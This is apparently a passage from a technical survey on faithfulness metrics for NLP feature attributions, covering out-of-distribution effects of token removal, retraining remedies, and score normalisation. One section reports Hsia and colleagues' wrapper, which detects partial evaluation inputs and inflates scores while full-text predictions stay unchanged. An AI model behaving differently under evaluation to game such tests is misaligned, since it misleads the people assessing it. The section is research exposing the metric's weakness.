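In the example from Basu and Chakraborty, the classifier's confidence in "positive" is 0.78 for the full phrase. Deleting the words outside the rationale leaves "gorgeous seductive" and lowers confidence to 0.72, so sufficiency is 0.06. Their infilling method replaces those words with words from other texts, which gives "gorgeous a seductive an" and a confidence of 0.61, so sufficiency is 0.17. The rationale and the classifier are the same in both tests, and the added words "a" and "an" express no opinion. The extra fall of 0.11 is therefore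 more likely to come from the odd wording than from lost evidence.

### The out-of-distribution objection

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores are based on the assumption that a fall in confidence is a sign of lost evidence. This is correct only if removing words takes away their evidence and has no other effect on the classifier.

Removing tokens also creates out-of-distribution inputs, because the classifier learned from whole texts, not texts with half their words missing. Its response to such inputs is largely accidental. Its confidence may fall because the input is strange, even if all the evidence is still there. It may also stay high after the evidence has gone, because the classifier happens to favour that class for strange inputs. From the score alone, a reader cannot tell these cases from a real loss of evidence or a real lack of effect.

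Suppose a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 for any jumbled text. For a negative review with a full-text confidence of 0.9, every rationale scores 0 on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. For a positive review with the same confidence, every rationale scores 0.8 on both. The scores then depend on the predicted class and not on the chosen words.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, report a milder version of this effect. When they blacked out parts of brain scans, their classifier shifted towards "healthy", even when the tumour remained visible. They measure this "missingness bias" by comparing how often a model predicts each class on full and partial inputs.

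According to *Robust Infidelity* (2023), models also respond differently from one another when tokens are masked step by step, because the masked texts fall outside the range of the training data. So if one classifier has a higher average score than another, that is weak evidence that its explanations are more faithful.

### Why sufficiency is more exposed at small k

At ERASER's cuts, comprehensiveness removes between 1 and 50 per cent of the tokens, while sufficiency removes between 50 and 99 per cent. Sufficiency therefore removes at least as much text at every cut as comprehensiveness does at its largest. At a cut of 5 per cent, a 20-token review loses one token for comprehensiveness and 19 for sufficiency.

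If the experimenter replaces removed tokens with mask tokens, the comprehensiveness cuts at 1, 5 and 10 per cent mask a share of the text within the usual range for pretraining, but none of the sufficiency cuts do. A poor sufficiency score for a one-word rationale may therefore mean that the word is weak evidence, or that the classifier cannot properly process a single word surrounded by mask tokens.

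ERASER's results for random rankings on e-SNLI fit this pattern. Keeping only random tokens lowered the classifier's confidence about six times as much as removing random tokens did. Some of that difference is due to lost evidence, since the sufficiency test removes much more text, but we cannot tell how much from the scores.

### Priors and random seeds

Hase and colleagues think the usual form of the objection is too weak. They argue that a given trained classifier's confidence clearly fell because the experimenter replaced some tokens, and that a classifier familiar with partial texts would be a different classifier.

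Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an explanation to show what the model learned to treat as evidence. For unfamiliar inputs, the output depends heavily on the model's prior (its tendencies before it learns the task), on training settings, and on the random seed that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training examples. An explanation or score computed from these inputs therefore reflects factors that nobody meant to ask about. Hase and colleagues call this "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

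They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the word always leaves a lone mask token, an input that never appeared in the dictionary. Suppose two training runs both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but the first gives the mask token 0.5 and the second gives it 0.9. The comprehensiveness of "superb" is then 0.45 in the first run and 0.05 in the second, although both models learned the same thing about the word.

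### Comparing the removal methods

Hase and colleagues also tested how missing words affect model accuracy. They trained BERT and RoBERTa with ten random seeds each on SNLI, the sentence-inference dataset on which e-SNLI is based, and on SST-2, then removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random. Since the removed tokens were the same for each removal method, they took lower accuracy to mean that a method produced inputs less like the training data.

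Attention masking and mask tokens did best. With BERT on SST-2, zero embeddings were up to 10.45 points less accurate than mask tokens. With RoBERTa on SST-2, deletion was up to 4.72 points less accurate than attention masking. Infilling was often more than 10 points behind the best method, even though it is meant to produce natural text.

However, the comparison put infilling at a disadvantage. For the other methods, Hase and colleagues took a majority vote over ten random removals per text, but they used only one for infilling because it was so slow. Filled-in words can also point to the wrong class, which lowers accuracy even when the text reads naturally.

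### Training on partial texts

Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds partial texts to the training data. For every text in a training batch, they added a copy with the same label that kept only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens, chosen at random. Accuracy on full texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. BERT's accuracy on partial SNLI texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared.

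They recommend combining this training with attention masking, mask tokens or deletion. For a model without this training, they recommend only attention masking or mask tokens.

The training also changed the explanation scores. The table gives results for BERT with attention masking, averaged over cuts of 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent and converted to ERASER's scale. The Anchors method searches for a set of words that almost always keeps the prediction the same.

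| Dataset | Attribution | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, partial texts added | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, partial texts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | LIME | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| | Anchors | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| BoolQ | LIME | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
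| | Anchors | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Comprehensiveness fell in five of the six rows. On SNLI, Anchors had better sufficiency than LIME on the ordinary models but worse sufficiency on the models given this training. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make good scores easier to obtain, because it is easier to find a set of words that pushes the confidence to 0 or 1.

Comprehensiveness may also be lower because having to predict the label from a tenth of the words encourages a model to learn every available cue. Removing the strongest cues then affects its prediction less, because it also relies on the rest. In that case, the lower scores would accurately describe the changed model.

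### Whether retraining answers the objection

The main objection to this remedy is that someone who wants to explain an existing classifier learns little from scores for a retrained one. The problem is most severe for ROAR (Remove and Retrain), which removes the supposedly important tokens from the training data and trains a new model on what is left. DeYoung and colleagues compare their averaged scores to ROAR but reuse the existing model each time they remove tokens. Madsen and colleagues object that ROAR takes a lot of computation, leaks information about the correct label and measures a different model from the one of interest. Hsia and colleagues also object that it measures a different model, and add that nobody has given a positive argument that such scores are useful.

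The reply is weaker against Counterfactual Training if developers use the method from the start, because they then test the same model they deploy. Madsen and colleagues do this, leaving half of each training batch intact and masking a random share of each text's tokens, from 0 to 100 per cent, in the other half. Before measuring faithfulness, they run a statistical test on the network's internal representations to check whether the masked texts still appear to be out of distribution. Passing the test cannot prove that the texts are in distribution, but earlier work had not checked at all. They applied the method to RoBERTa on 16 datasets.

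Evaluating a classifier already in use still requires choosing how to remove tokens. *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the model to reduce the out-of-distribution problem. Basu and Chakraborty object that testing the fine-tuned model shows whether the model would be faithful if it understood partial inputs, while an auditor needs to know about the model "as deployed".

Sridhar and colleagues correct the classifier's outputs without changing the classifier. They fit a linear transformation of the logits so that predictions for partial inputs match those for full inputs, ideally with a separate transformation for each fraction of the input removed. They tested it on medical images, patient data, and medical exam questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The correction often reduced missingness bias more than retraining did.

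However, its target is the full-text prediction even when the removed words contained all the evidence for it. It may therefore hide some justified losses of confidence. Their measure of bias would not reveal this, because it compares only the overall frequency of each class.

### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

Hsia and colleagues show how much a classifier's response to partial texts can change the scores while the explanations stay the same. They put a wrapper around a BERT classifier and use a second BERT model as a detector. They train the detector to distinguish full texts, rationales alone and texts without their rationales. It also identifies which label each partial text came from, so a task with two classes has five cases.

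The wrapper passes full texts to the original classifier. It gives "positive" a confidence of 1 if the detector recognises the input as a rationale for "positive", and 0 if the detector recognises it as a text with such a rationale removed. This is meant to bring both scores to the limits set by the full-text confidence.

The rationales were the top 10 per cent of tokens, and each attribution method had its own detector. The results below use ERASER's form.

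| Dataset | Attribution | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| | LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| BoolQ | Attention | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.01 | −0.16 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
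| | LIME | 0.09 | 0.73 | −0.08 | −0.26 |
| | Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

The classifier's F1 scores on full texts were unchanged, at 92.4 on Movies and 58.4 on BoolQ. The detector recognised 99 per cent of full texts, so nearly all predictions and explanations stayed the same. On BoolQ, randomly chosen words scored far better with the wrapper than any real attribution did without it. Sufficiency improved less than comprehensiveness because it had less room to improve. On Movies, the original classifier's confidence already averaged 86 per cent when it was given only the rationale.

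The same explanations received both sets of scores, so a high score does not imply a better explanation. The experiment does not show that ordinary classifiers behave this way, because Hsia and colleagues built the wrapper to exploit the test. They note that the wrapper may fail if an attribution method produces partial texts that look natural. The result is most worrying for public rankings in which developers submit their own models, and less so for comparisons of two attributions on one unmodified classifier.

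Training on partial texts does not prevent every such trick. EVAL-X, a test for select-then-predict models, uses a separate network trained on randomly masked texts to check whether a rationale contains real evidence or only a code for the prediction. Hsia and colleagues took a classifier's predicted label and picked the ten words in the review most typical of that label in the training data, without looking at how the classifier had used them. EVAL-X still predicted the correct label from these words 83.7 per cent of the time, close enough to the classifier's 92.5 per cent on full reviews to pass the test.

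### Removal in current language models

Many current classifiers are large language models that receive the text in a prompt and answer with a label. Most of them learned by predicting the next token, so they have no trained symbol for a missing word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that such models never learned to treat zero embeddings or padding tokens as an absence of information. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), by contrast, replaces words with mask tokens, arguing that this avoids out-of-distribution effects.

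A small test by Basu and Chakraborty suggests caution about replacing tokens with fillers in models like GPT-2. They kept the top 20 per cent of tokens in SST-2 sentences, deleted the rest or replaced them with fillers, and measured how often the rationale preserved GPT-2's prediction better than random tokens did. Attention rationales did better 59.8 per cent of the time with deletion, but only 12.9 per cent with unknown tokens and 13.4 per cent with padding tokens. They attribute the lower rates to degenerate outputs.

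Researchers have not settled on one method. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces the top tokens with whitespace, and *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences with end-of-sequence tokens. *Jacobian Scopes* uses zero embeddings in its main test. When the test was repeated with padding tokens, the paper's own methods were again best or tied for best in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The paper avoids start and end-of-text markers because they can attract a disproportionate share of the model's attention, although the padding token it uses for Qwen is also Qwen's end marker. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) advises comparing results only when they use the same removal method.

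After choosing a removal method, the experimenter still has to decide whether the model should recompute its attention. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) propose two versions of their test, which blanks tokens at random, with probabilities based on their attribution scores. In one version, the model recomputes its attention for the altered text, so the change in output includes the effect of the change in attention. In the other, the model keeps its attention from the original text, and only the content of the removed tokens changes.

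Basu and Chakraborty ran the largest comparison of removal methods for these models, testing seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the top 20 per cent of tokens and either deleted the rest or infilled them with words from other texts. The table gives some of the win rates against 50 random token sets of the same size.

| Model | Dataset | Attribution | Deletion | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
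| Llama 3.2 | e-SNLI | Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | e-SNLI | Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | IMDB | Attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | e-SNLI | Attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention is slightly better than gradients when tokens are deleted, but much worse when they are infilled. On IMDB, infilling gives the higher win rate for most models, probably because deleting four-fifths of a long review leaves little that resembles a review. These effects are unusually large. On short texts, the median gap between the two removal methods was 1.7 points. In five of 28 combinations of model and dataset, the choice of removal method moved attention across the researchers' 55 per cent threshold for positive evidence.

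Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting at least two removal methods and treat agreement between them as strong evidence. But their two methods could agree because they damage the text in similar ways. Both discard 80 per cent of the original words, and infilling with random words from other texts does not produce normal sentences either.

Their comparison with random tokens addresses the objection more directly, because the random sets lose the same amount of text by the same method. In a related test, they removed steps from the written reasoning of large models. For Llama-70B on film-review sentences, the chosen steps had a high comprehensiveness of 0.86 but a win rate of only 20 per cent against random steps, because removing almost anything lowered the model's confidence. A random comparison can reveal this general damage, but not damage that depends on which words are missing. For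 example, removing the verbs from a sentence may confuse a model more than removing the same number of adjectives, even if the adjectives decided the label.

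## Normalised versions of the scores

If a classifier predicts "no attack" for an empty text, an empty rationale for that prediction will get an almost perfect sufficiency score, as it did for the friendly Wikipedia comment that Carton and colleagues examined. The score reflects the classifier's default answer, not the quality of the rationale.

Normalised scores are meant to remove this influence by rescaling each score with reference values for the same classifier and text. Carton and colleagues use the null difference. Edin and colleagues use the lowest and highest scores that any ranking of the tokens could receive.

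### Rescaling by the null difference

Carton and colleagues start from clipped scores, for which higher is always better. Let p(x) be the confidence in the predicted class on the full text, p(r) the confidence on the rationale alone, p(x\r) the confidence without the rationale, and p(∅) the confidence on an empty text. Then:

Suff(r) = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(r))

Comp(r) = max(0, p(x) − p(x\r))

NullDiff = max(0, p(x) − p(∅))

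The normalised scores are:

NormSuff(r) = (Suff(r) − Suff(∅)) / (1 − Suff(∅))

NormComp(r) = Comp(r) / NullDiff

Results below 0 are set to 0, and results above 1 are set to 1. Since Suff(∅) equals 1 − NullDiff, the first formula simplifies to 1 − (confidence lost on the rationale alone) / NullDiff. NormSuff is the share of the null difference that the rationale preserves, and NormComp is the share lost when the rationale is removed. Both scores are 0 for an empty rationale and 1 for the whole text. For the friendly comment, normalisation lowers the sufficiency of the empty rationale from 0.971 in the clipped form to 0.

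The null difference is 0.7 in the earlier 20-token example, which has two redundant cues and one separate cue. The two attributions score as follows.

| Tokens in the rationale | NormComp, A | NormComp, B | NormSuff, A | NormSuff, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 3 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing every score by 0.7 cannot change the order of the scores, so A and B still swap ranks between one token and two. More generally, Shanklin and colleagues state that multiplying scores by a positive factor and adding a shift leaves the ranking of explanations unchanged if the factor and the shift depend only on the model and the text.

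The rescaling makes the two scores comparable. If the effects of the tokens inside and outside a rationale simply add up, NormSuff and NormComp are equal, as they are for A's first token (0.29) and B's first two (0.71). NormSuff is higher when the rest of the text contains a redundant cue. B's first token scores 0.71 on NormSuff and 0 on NormComp because the other cue can replace it. NormComp is higher when the rationale's effect depends on words outside it, as with "sits" and "laying" in the couch example.

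### Bias towards one class

The null difference depends largely on which class the classifier favours on an empty text. Suppose a fact-checking model gives "supports" a probability of 0.9 on an empty text. If it then predicts "supports" for one claim and "refutes" for another, both with a confidence of 0.95, the null differences are 0.05 and 0.85. Removing all the evidence for the first claim hardly changes the model's confidence, so even an excellent rationale will usually have low comprehensiveness.

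Carton and colleagues saw this pattern in RoBERTa's results on FEVER. Removing the human highlights lowered the model's confidence more for "refutes" than for "supports", but after normalisation the two classes had about the same comprehensiveness. They concluded that the original gap came from the model's bias.

On the Wikipedia comments, sufficiency had been higher for "no attack", the class with few or no highlighted words. After normalisation it was much lower for that class, which means its rationales gave the classifier barely more information than an empty text. On film reviews and MultiRC, comprehensiveness still differed between classes after normalisation, so the model's default answer could not explain the gap.

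A balanced dataset doesn't guarantee a small bias. The three classes of e-SNLI are about equally common, yet the model was still biased towards "neutral". The null difference also depends on how well the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy, so two models with the same default class can have quite different reference values.

### Small null differences

Dividing by a small null difference magnifies small changes in confidence. For the friendly comment, the null difference is 0.029, so if highlighting one word raised the confidence on the rationale by 0.01, NormSuff would rise from 0 to 0.34.

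This affected one of Carton and colleagues' comparisons between models. Normalisation generally corrected the tendency of weaker models to have better sufficiency, but it also gave logistic regression very high scores on both measures for film-review snippets. The model's low confidence made the null differences small, and dividing by them inflated the scores, so the high scores are weak evidence about the highlights.

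Small null differences can also change which attribution method has the better average, even though normalisation preserves the order on each text. Suppose two methods, P and Q, explain the same two predictions:

| | Null difference | Comprehensiveness, P | Comprehensiveness, Q | NormComp, P | NormComp, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Text 2 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
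| Average | | 0.24 | **0.315** | **0.65** | 0.525 |

Q has the better raw average because it does better on the text where confidence can fall a long way. P has the better normalised average because a difference of 0.05 on the second text counts for more than a difference of 0.2 on the first after normalisation. Both averages are valid, but the raw one gives more weight to texts with large changes in confidence, while the normalised one measures each text on its own scale.

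The formulas are undefined when the classifier is at least as confident about an empty text as about the full one, because the null difference is then 0. This is most likely for the default class, where normalisation is most needed. A paper therefore has to report how many such texts there are and whether they were dropped or assigned a score.

Basu and Chakraborty use a version of NormSuff without clipping:

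(p(r) − p(∅)) / (p(x) − p(∅))

In their film-review phrase, the confidence is 0.78 on the full text and 0.50 on an empty one, a null difference of 0.28. The rationale keeps 79 per cent of that difference when the other words are deleted and 39 per cent when they are infilled. Dividing the raw sufficiency scores by the null difference widens the gap between them from 0.11 to about 0.4.

They mainly report win rates against random tokens, which stay stable when the denominator is small, but a negative denominator reverses the comparison. If the confidence is 0.70 on the full text and 0.80 on an empty one, a rationale with a confidence of 0.75 scores 0.5, while one with 0.60 scores 2. Applied as written, the formula then gives a higher score to the rationale that preserves less of the prediction.

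### What clipping hides

Clipping negative scores to 0 treats a gain in confidence as no change. Suppose a classifier labels the review "great but slow" as positive. Removing "slow" raises its confidence by 0.2, and removing "but" has no effect, so their raw comprehensiveness scores are −0.2 and 0. After clipping, both words score 0, and a reader can no longer tell an irrelevant rationale from one that lowers confidence in the prediction.

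For sufficiency, the loss of detail is partly an advantage. ERASER's form gives a better score to a rationale that leaves out counterevidence. In the clipped form, a rationale with only the praise and one that also includes the complaints can both get the maximum score.

The second round of clipping, after the division, matters for phrases like "not bad". In the earlier invented review, the full text has a confidence of 0.9 and the null difference is 0.4. Removing only "not" lowers the confidence by 0.8, so NormComp would be 2 without clipping. Removing the whole phrase lowers it by 0.4, which gives a NormComp of 1. Clipping reduces the 2 to 1, so the two rationales have equal comprehensiveness. NormSuff correctly distinguishes them, with a score of 0 for "not" and 1 for the whole phrase.

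Clipping each text's score at 0 before averaging also raises dataset scores. If removing irrelevant words raises the confidence by 0.1 on half the texts and lowers it by 0.1 on the other half, the raw average is 0 but the clipped average is 0.05. This hardly affected Carton and colleagues' results, but it could matter more for weak attributions, whose scores are close to 0.

### Different empty texts and a misprinted formula

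The null difference also depends on what counts as an empty text. Carton and colleagues remove every word but keep the markers that BERT-style models expect. Chrysostomou and Aletras use a sequence of zeros in their work on choosing k for each text. For models that receive instructions, Basu and Chakraborty keep the instruction and leave the text blank, so the reference value includes any preference the instruction creates.

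If the experimenter creates the empty text by one method and removes rationales by another, the fixed points no longer hold. A rationale containing the whole text might then have a NormComp of 0.8 or 1.2 instead of 1.

Errors in printed formulas can also mislead readers who want to reproduce published scores. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) gives the denominator of NormSuff as 1 − Suff(r), whereas Carton and colleagues use 1 − Suff(∅). With the printed version, B's one-token rationale in the 20-token example would score 2.5 instead of 0.71, and A's two-token rationale would require division by zero. Division by zero would also occur whenever the rationale is the whole text. Ferreira and colleagues plot scores for that case, so they presumably used the correct formula in their calculations.

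### Rescaling by the best and worst rankings

The null difference corrects for the classifier's confidence once all the text is removed. It doesn't account for how that confidence changes as tokens are removed one by one, which depends on the model. *Normalized AOPC* (ACL 2025) addresses this problem.

In the every-step average that Edin and colleagues use, comprehensiveness and sufficiency differ only in whether the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked tokens go first. The best possible comprehensiveness is therefore the highest AOPC of any ordering, and the best possible sufficiency is the lowest. Normalized AOPC places a score between these limits:

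NAOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

Comprehensiveness is then best at 1 and sufficiency at 0. This formula is the one in the algorithm that Edin and colleagues provide. Equation 8 in their paper, including the conference proceedings version, subtracts the upper limit in the numerator instead. That subtraction would make every score 1 lower, with a range from −1 to 0, but would not change any ranking.

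They motivate the method with four small models. Each has four inputs, x1 to x4, which are 1 when present and 0 when removed:

- f1 = 0.2·x1 + 0.3·x2 + 0.1·x3 + 0.4·x4
- f2 = 0.0·x1 + 0.1·x2 + 0.7·x3 + 0.2·x4
- f3 = 0.7·(x1 or x2) + 0.3·(x3 or x4)
- f4 = 0.7·(x1 and x2) + 0.3·(x3 and x4)

The first two models are linear, so the correct attribution for each input is its weight. For f1, removing the inputs from the largest weight to the smallest lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which averages 0.75. For f2, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. Both attributions are correct, but the second scores higher because f2 relies mostly on one input. Sufficiency is also better for f2, at 0.35 against 0.50. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few inputs may be good in a model, but argue that researchers should measure it separately.

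In f3, either token of a pair is enough, as with "great" and "superb". In f4, a pair has an effect only when both tokens are present. The table gives the limits for all four models and the average over all orderings, which is the expected score of a random ranking.

| Model | Lower limit | Upper limit | Null difference | Random ranking | Random ranking, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
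| f2 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| f3 | 0.325 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.417 | 0.33 |
| f4 | 0.65 | 0.925 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.67 |

The best ranking for f3 has a comprehensiveness of 0.60, while the worst ranking for f4 has 0.65, so f4 gets the higher raw score whatever attributions are used. Dividing by the null difference doesn't change the scores, because it is 1 for all four models.

Normalized AOPC gives the best ranking of each model a comprehensiveness of 1, but the meaning of a score of 0.5 still depends on the model. This score is no better than chance for f1 and f2, better than chance for f3, and worse than chance for f4. Comparing models therefore requires the score of a random ranking as well as the two limits.

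A single ranking may also be unable to reach the limits for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. For f3, the highest comprehensiveness requires removing x1 and x2 first, since only removing both lowers the output by 0.7. The best sufficiency requires ranking one input from each pair at the top, because those two inputs alone preserve the full output. A ranking with a normalised comprehensiveness of 1 has a normalised sufficiency of 0.27 at best, and a ranking with a normalised sufficiency of 0 has a comprehensiveness of at most 0.36. An imperfect score on one measure therefore does not always indicate a fault in the attribution.

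### Finding the limits

The exact method tries all N! orderings of a text's N tokens, which is 120 orderings for five tokens and about 479 million for twelve. Edin and colleagues used it only on texts with up to 12 words. Many orderings produce the same shortened texts, so a program that stores each result needs at most 2^N runs of the model, or 4,096 for twelve tokens. For a hundred tokens, that limit is about 10^30 runs, which is not feasible.

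For longer texts they use beam search, which keeps only a fixed number B of promising orderings:

1. Start with an empty ordering.
2. Extend every stored ordering by each token it does not yet contain.
3. Mask the tokens in each extended ordering, run the model, and add the drop in confidence to the ordering's running total.
4. Keep the B orderings with the highest totals and return to step 2 until every token has a place.

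A second search keeps the lowest totals to find the lower limit. The two searches need about B·N² runs of the model, compared with N for an ordinary AOPC score. To choose B, Edin and colleagues start at 1 and keep doubling it until two doublings in a row hardly change the limits.

A beam width of 5 was enough for most of the datasets tested. At that width, a text of 100 tokens needs about 50,000 model runs, which took BERT about a minute on an A100 graphics card. A text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. The limits don't depend on the attribution method, so researchers can calculate them once for each model and dataset and reuse them for every method.

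AG News, a collection of short news articles, needed a beam of 1,000. An article of the median length, 37 words, then takes about 1.4 million runs, slightly more than a 512-token text takes with a beam of 5. Edin and colleagues suspect that some words in these articles affect the prediction only when removed together, but they did not test this.

In the 20-token example, such words cause a narrow search to miss a better ranking. With a beam of 1, the search for the upper limit starts with the separate cue d, because removing either redundant cue alone changes nothing, and it ends with A's ranking and an AOPC of 0.65. B's ranking removes both redundant cues first, which gains nothing at the first step but more at the second, and it scores 0.655. B would then have a normalised comprehensiveness slightly above 1. A beam that is too narrow can only underestimate the upper limit and overestimate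 the lower one, so scores outside 0 to 1 are a sign that the beam should be wider.

### Effects on published comparisons

Edin and colleagues tested twelve models based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, with eight attribution methods and five datasets. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit of comprehensiveness was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second.

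Kendall correlations between the raw and normalised results on the longer texts measure how much normalisation changed the rankings. A value of 1 means the order stayed the same. Without ties, 0.5 means a quarter of all pairs switched order.

| Dataset | Order of models, comprehensiveness | Order of models, sufficiency | Order of methods, comprehensiveness | Order of methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
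| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation mostly preserved the order of attribution methods within a model but often changed the order of models. On SST-2, more than a quarter of model pairs swapped places on sufficiency. On SNLI, however, normalisation left the order of models on sufficiency unchanged but altered the order of methods. The figures for SNLI and AG News are less reliable than the others because most of the models classify sentiment, which left few for these two tasks.

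Normalised scores still differed between models. DecompX, an attribution method that tracks each token's contribution through all layers of a network, was the best method on the longer Yelp reviews. Its normalised comprehensiveness was 0.75 for a BERT model trained on IMDB and 0.44 for the corresponding RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa combines words in ways that existing attribution methods do not account for. The result fits that explanation, but it would also fit if the RoBERTa model reacted unusually to masked text.

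They found eleven studies at leading conferences that compare AOPC scores across models, and warned that these studies' conclusions may be wrong. One of the eleven had already rescaled its scores by the null difference. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained BERT models on one set of reviews and tested the attributions on others. They expected explanations to become less faithful on unfamiliar data, but the scores often rose.

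For a model trained on Yelp, the best method's NormSuff was 0.32 on Yelp and 0.45 on film-review sentences. The score of random rankings rose more, from 0.23 to 0.41, so the method's lead over them fell from 0.09 to 0.04. Chrysostomou and Aletras call the apparent improvement misleading and recommend reporting a random baseline with the scores.

A normalised score can be compared with the random baseline by division or subtraction. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* rescales by the null difference and then divides by the random score. On comprehensiveness, attributions for a French RoBERTa model scored 1.51 times the random baseline on average, against 1.06 for the multilingual XLM-R. But a normalised score cannot exceed 1, so a model with a random score of 0.7 cannot have a ratio above 1.43, while one with a random score of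 0.2 can reach 5. Subtracting the random score avoids the inflated ratios that small baselines produce, but it still leaves less room for improvement when the baseline is high.

Raw scores remain common in work that changes the model. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) studies how removing attention layers from language models affects the faithfulness of explanations, using both ERASER scores on their original scale from −1 to 1. Removing layers can change a model's confidence and the number of words it relies on, and either change could alter the scores even if the attributions describe the original and pruned models equally well.

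### Choosing a normalisation

The right score depends on what is being compared:

| Comparison | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| Two explanations of one prediction | Raw scores, because normalisation cannot reverse their order |
| Attribution methods on one model and dataset | Usually raw scores, with a check that a few texts do not decide the average |
| One set of human highlights across classes or models | NormSuff and NormComp, with the null differences |
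| Attributions across models or datasets | Normalized AOPC, with a random ranking on the same scale |

Edin and colleagues recommend normalising even when two models differ only in their random seeds. However, Normalized AOPC cannot replace the null difference for human highlights, because it requires the tokens to be in an order, which a set of highlighted words doesn't provide.

Neither method corrects for the length of a rationale, so adding irrelevant words still doesn't worsen the scores. Normalized AOPC also leaves the scores close together when most tokens are irrelevant. In the 20-token example, the limits are 0.045 and 0.655, so the normalised comprehensiveness is 0.99 for A and 1 for B. The worst ranking puts all 17 irrelevant tokens first, so almost any sensible ranking scores very well by comparison.

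Both methods are also still affected by out-of-distribution inputs. The null difference depends on the classifier's response to an empty text, which is very unlike its training data. Normalized AOPC depends on thousands of partly masked texts, from which the search picks those with the most extreme results. If the classifier happens to give very low confidence to some odd combination of words, the ranking that produced it can set the upper limit, and a faithful attribution would then receive a lower normalised score.

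## Soft erasure in proportion to attribution

A top-k test ignores the sizes of the attribution scores, and its result depends on k. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, try to solve both problems with soft erasure, which partly blanks each token's embedding according to the token's score. They also expected this to produce fewer out-of-distribution inputs than removing whole tokens.

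### The random mask

Let a_i be the importance of token i, on a scale from 0 to 1, and e_i its embedding. Soft erasure multiplies the embedding, entry by entry, by a random mask u_i of zeros and ones:

e'_i = e_i ⊙ u_i

Each entry of the mask is 1 with probability q_i. For sufficiency, q_i = a_i, so important tokens keep most of their embedding. For comprehensiveness, q_i = 1 − a_i, so important tokens lose most of it. Let x_keep and x_remove be the two resulting texts. The scores are:

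Soft-NS = (1 − max(0, p(x) − p(x_keep)) − S(∅)) / (1 − S(∅))

Soft-NC = max(0, p(x) − p(x_remove)) / (1 − S(∅))

These are the normalised scores of Carton and colleagues, computed on a partly blanked text instead of a shortened one. S(∅) is the sufficiency of an empty text, here a sequence of zeros, and 1 − S(∅) is the null difference. Higher is better for both normalised scores.

In a simple example, a classifier reads the three-token review "great fun film". Its confidence in "positive" starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.3 for "great" and 0.1 for "fun", while "film" has no effect. Each token's embedding has ten numbers, and blanking a fraction of them removes the same fraction of the token's effect.

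| Token | Effect | Score | Numbers kept for sufficiency | Effect left | Numbers kept for comprehensiveness | Effect left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.3 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.03 |
| fun | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.03 | 7 | 0.07 |
| film | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

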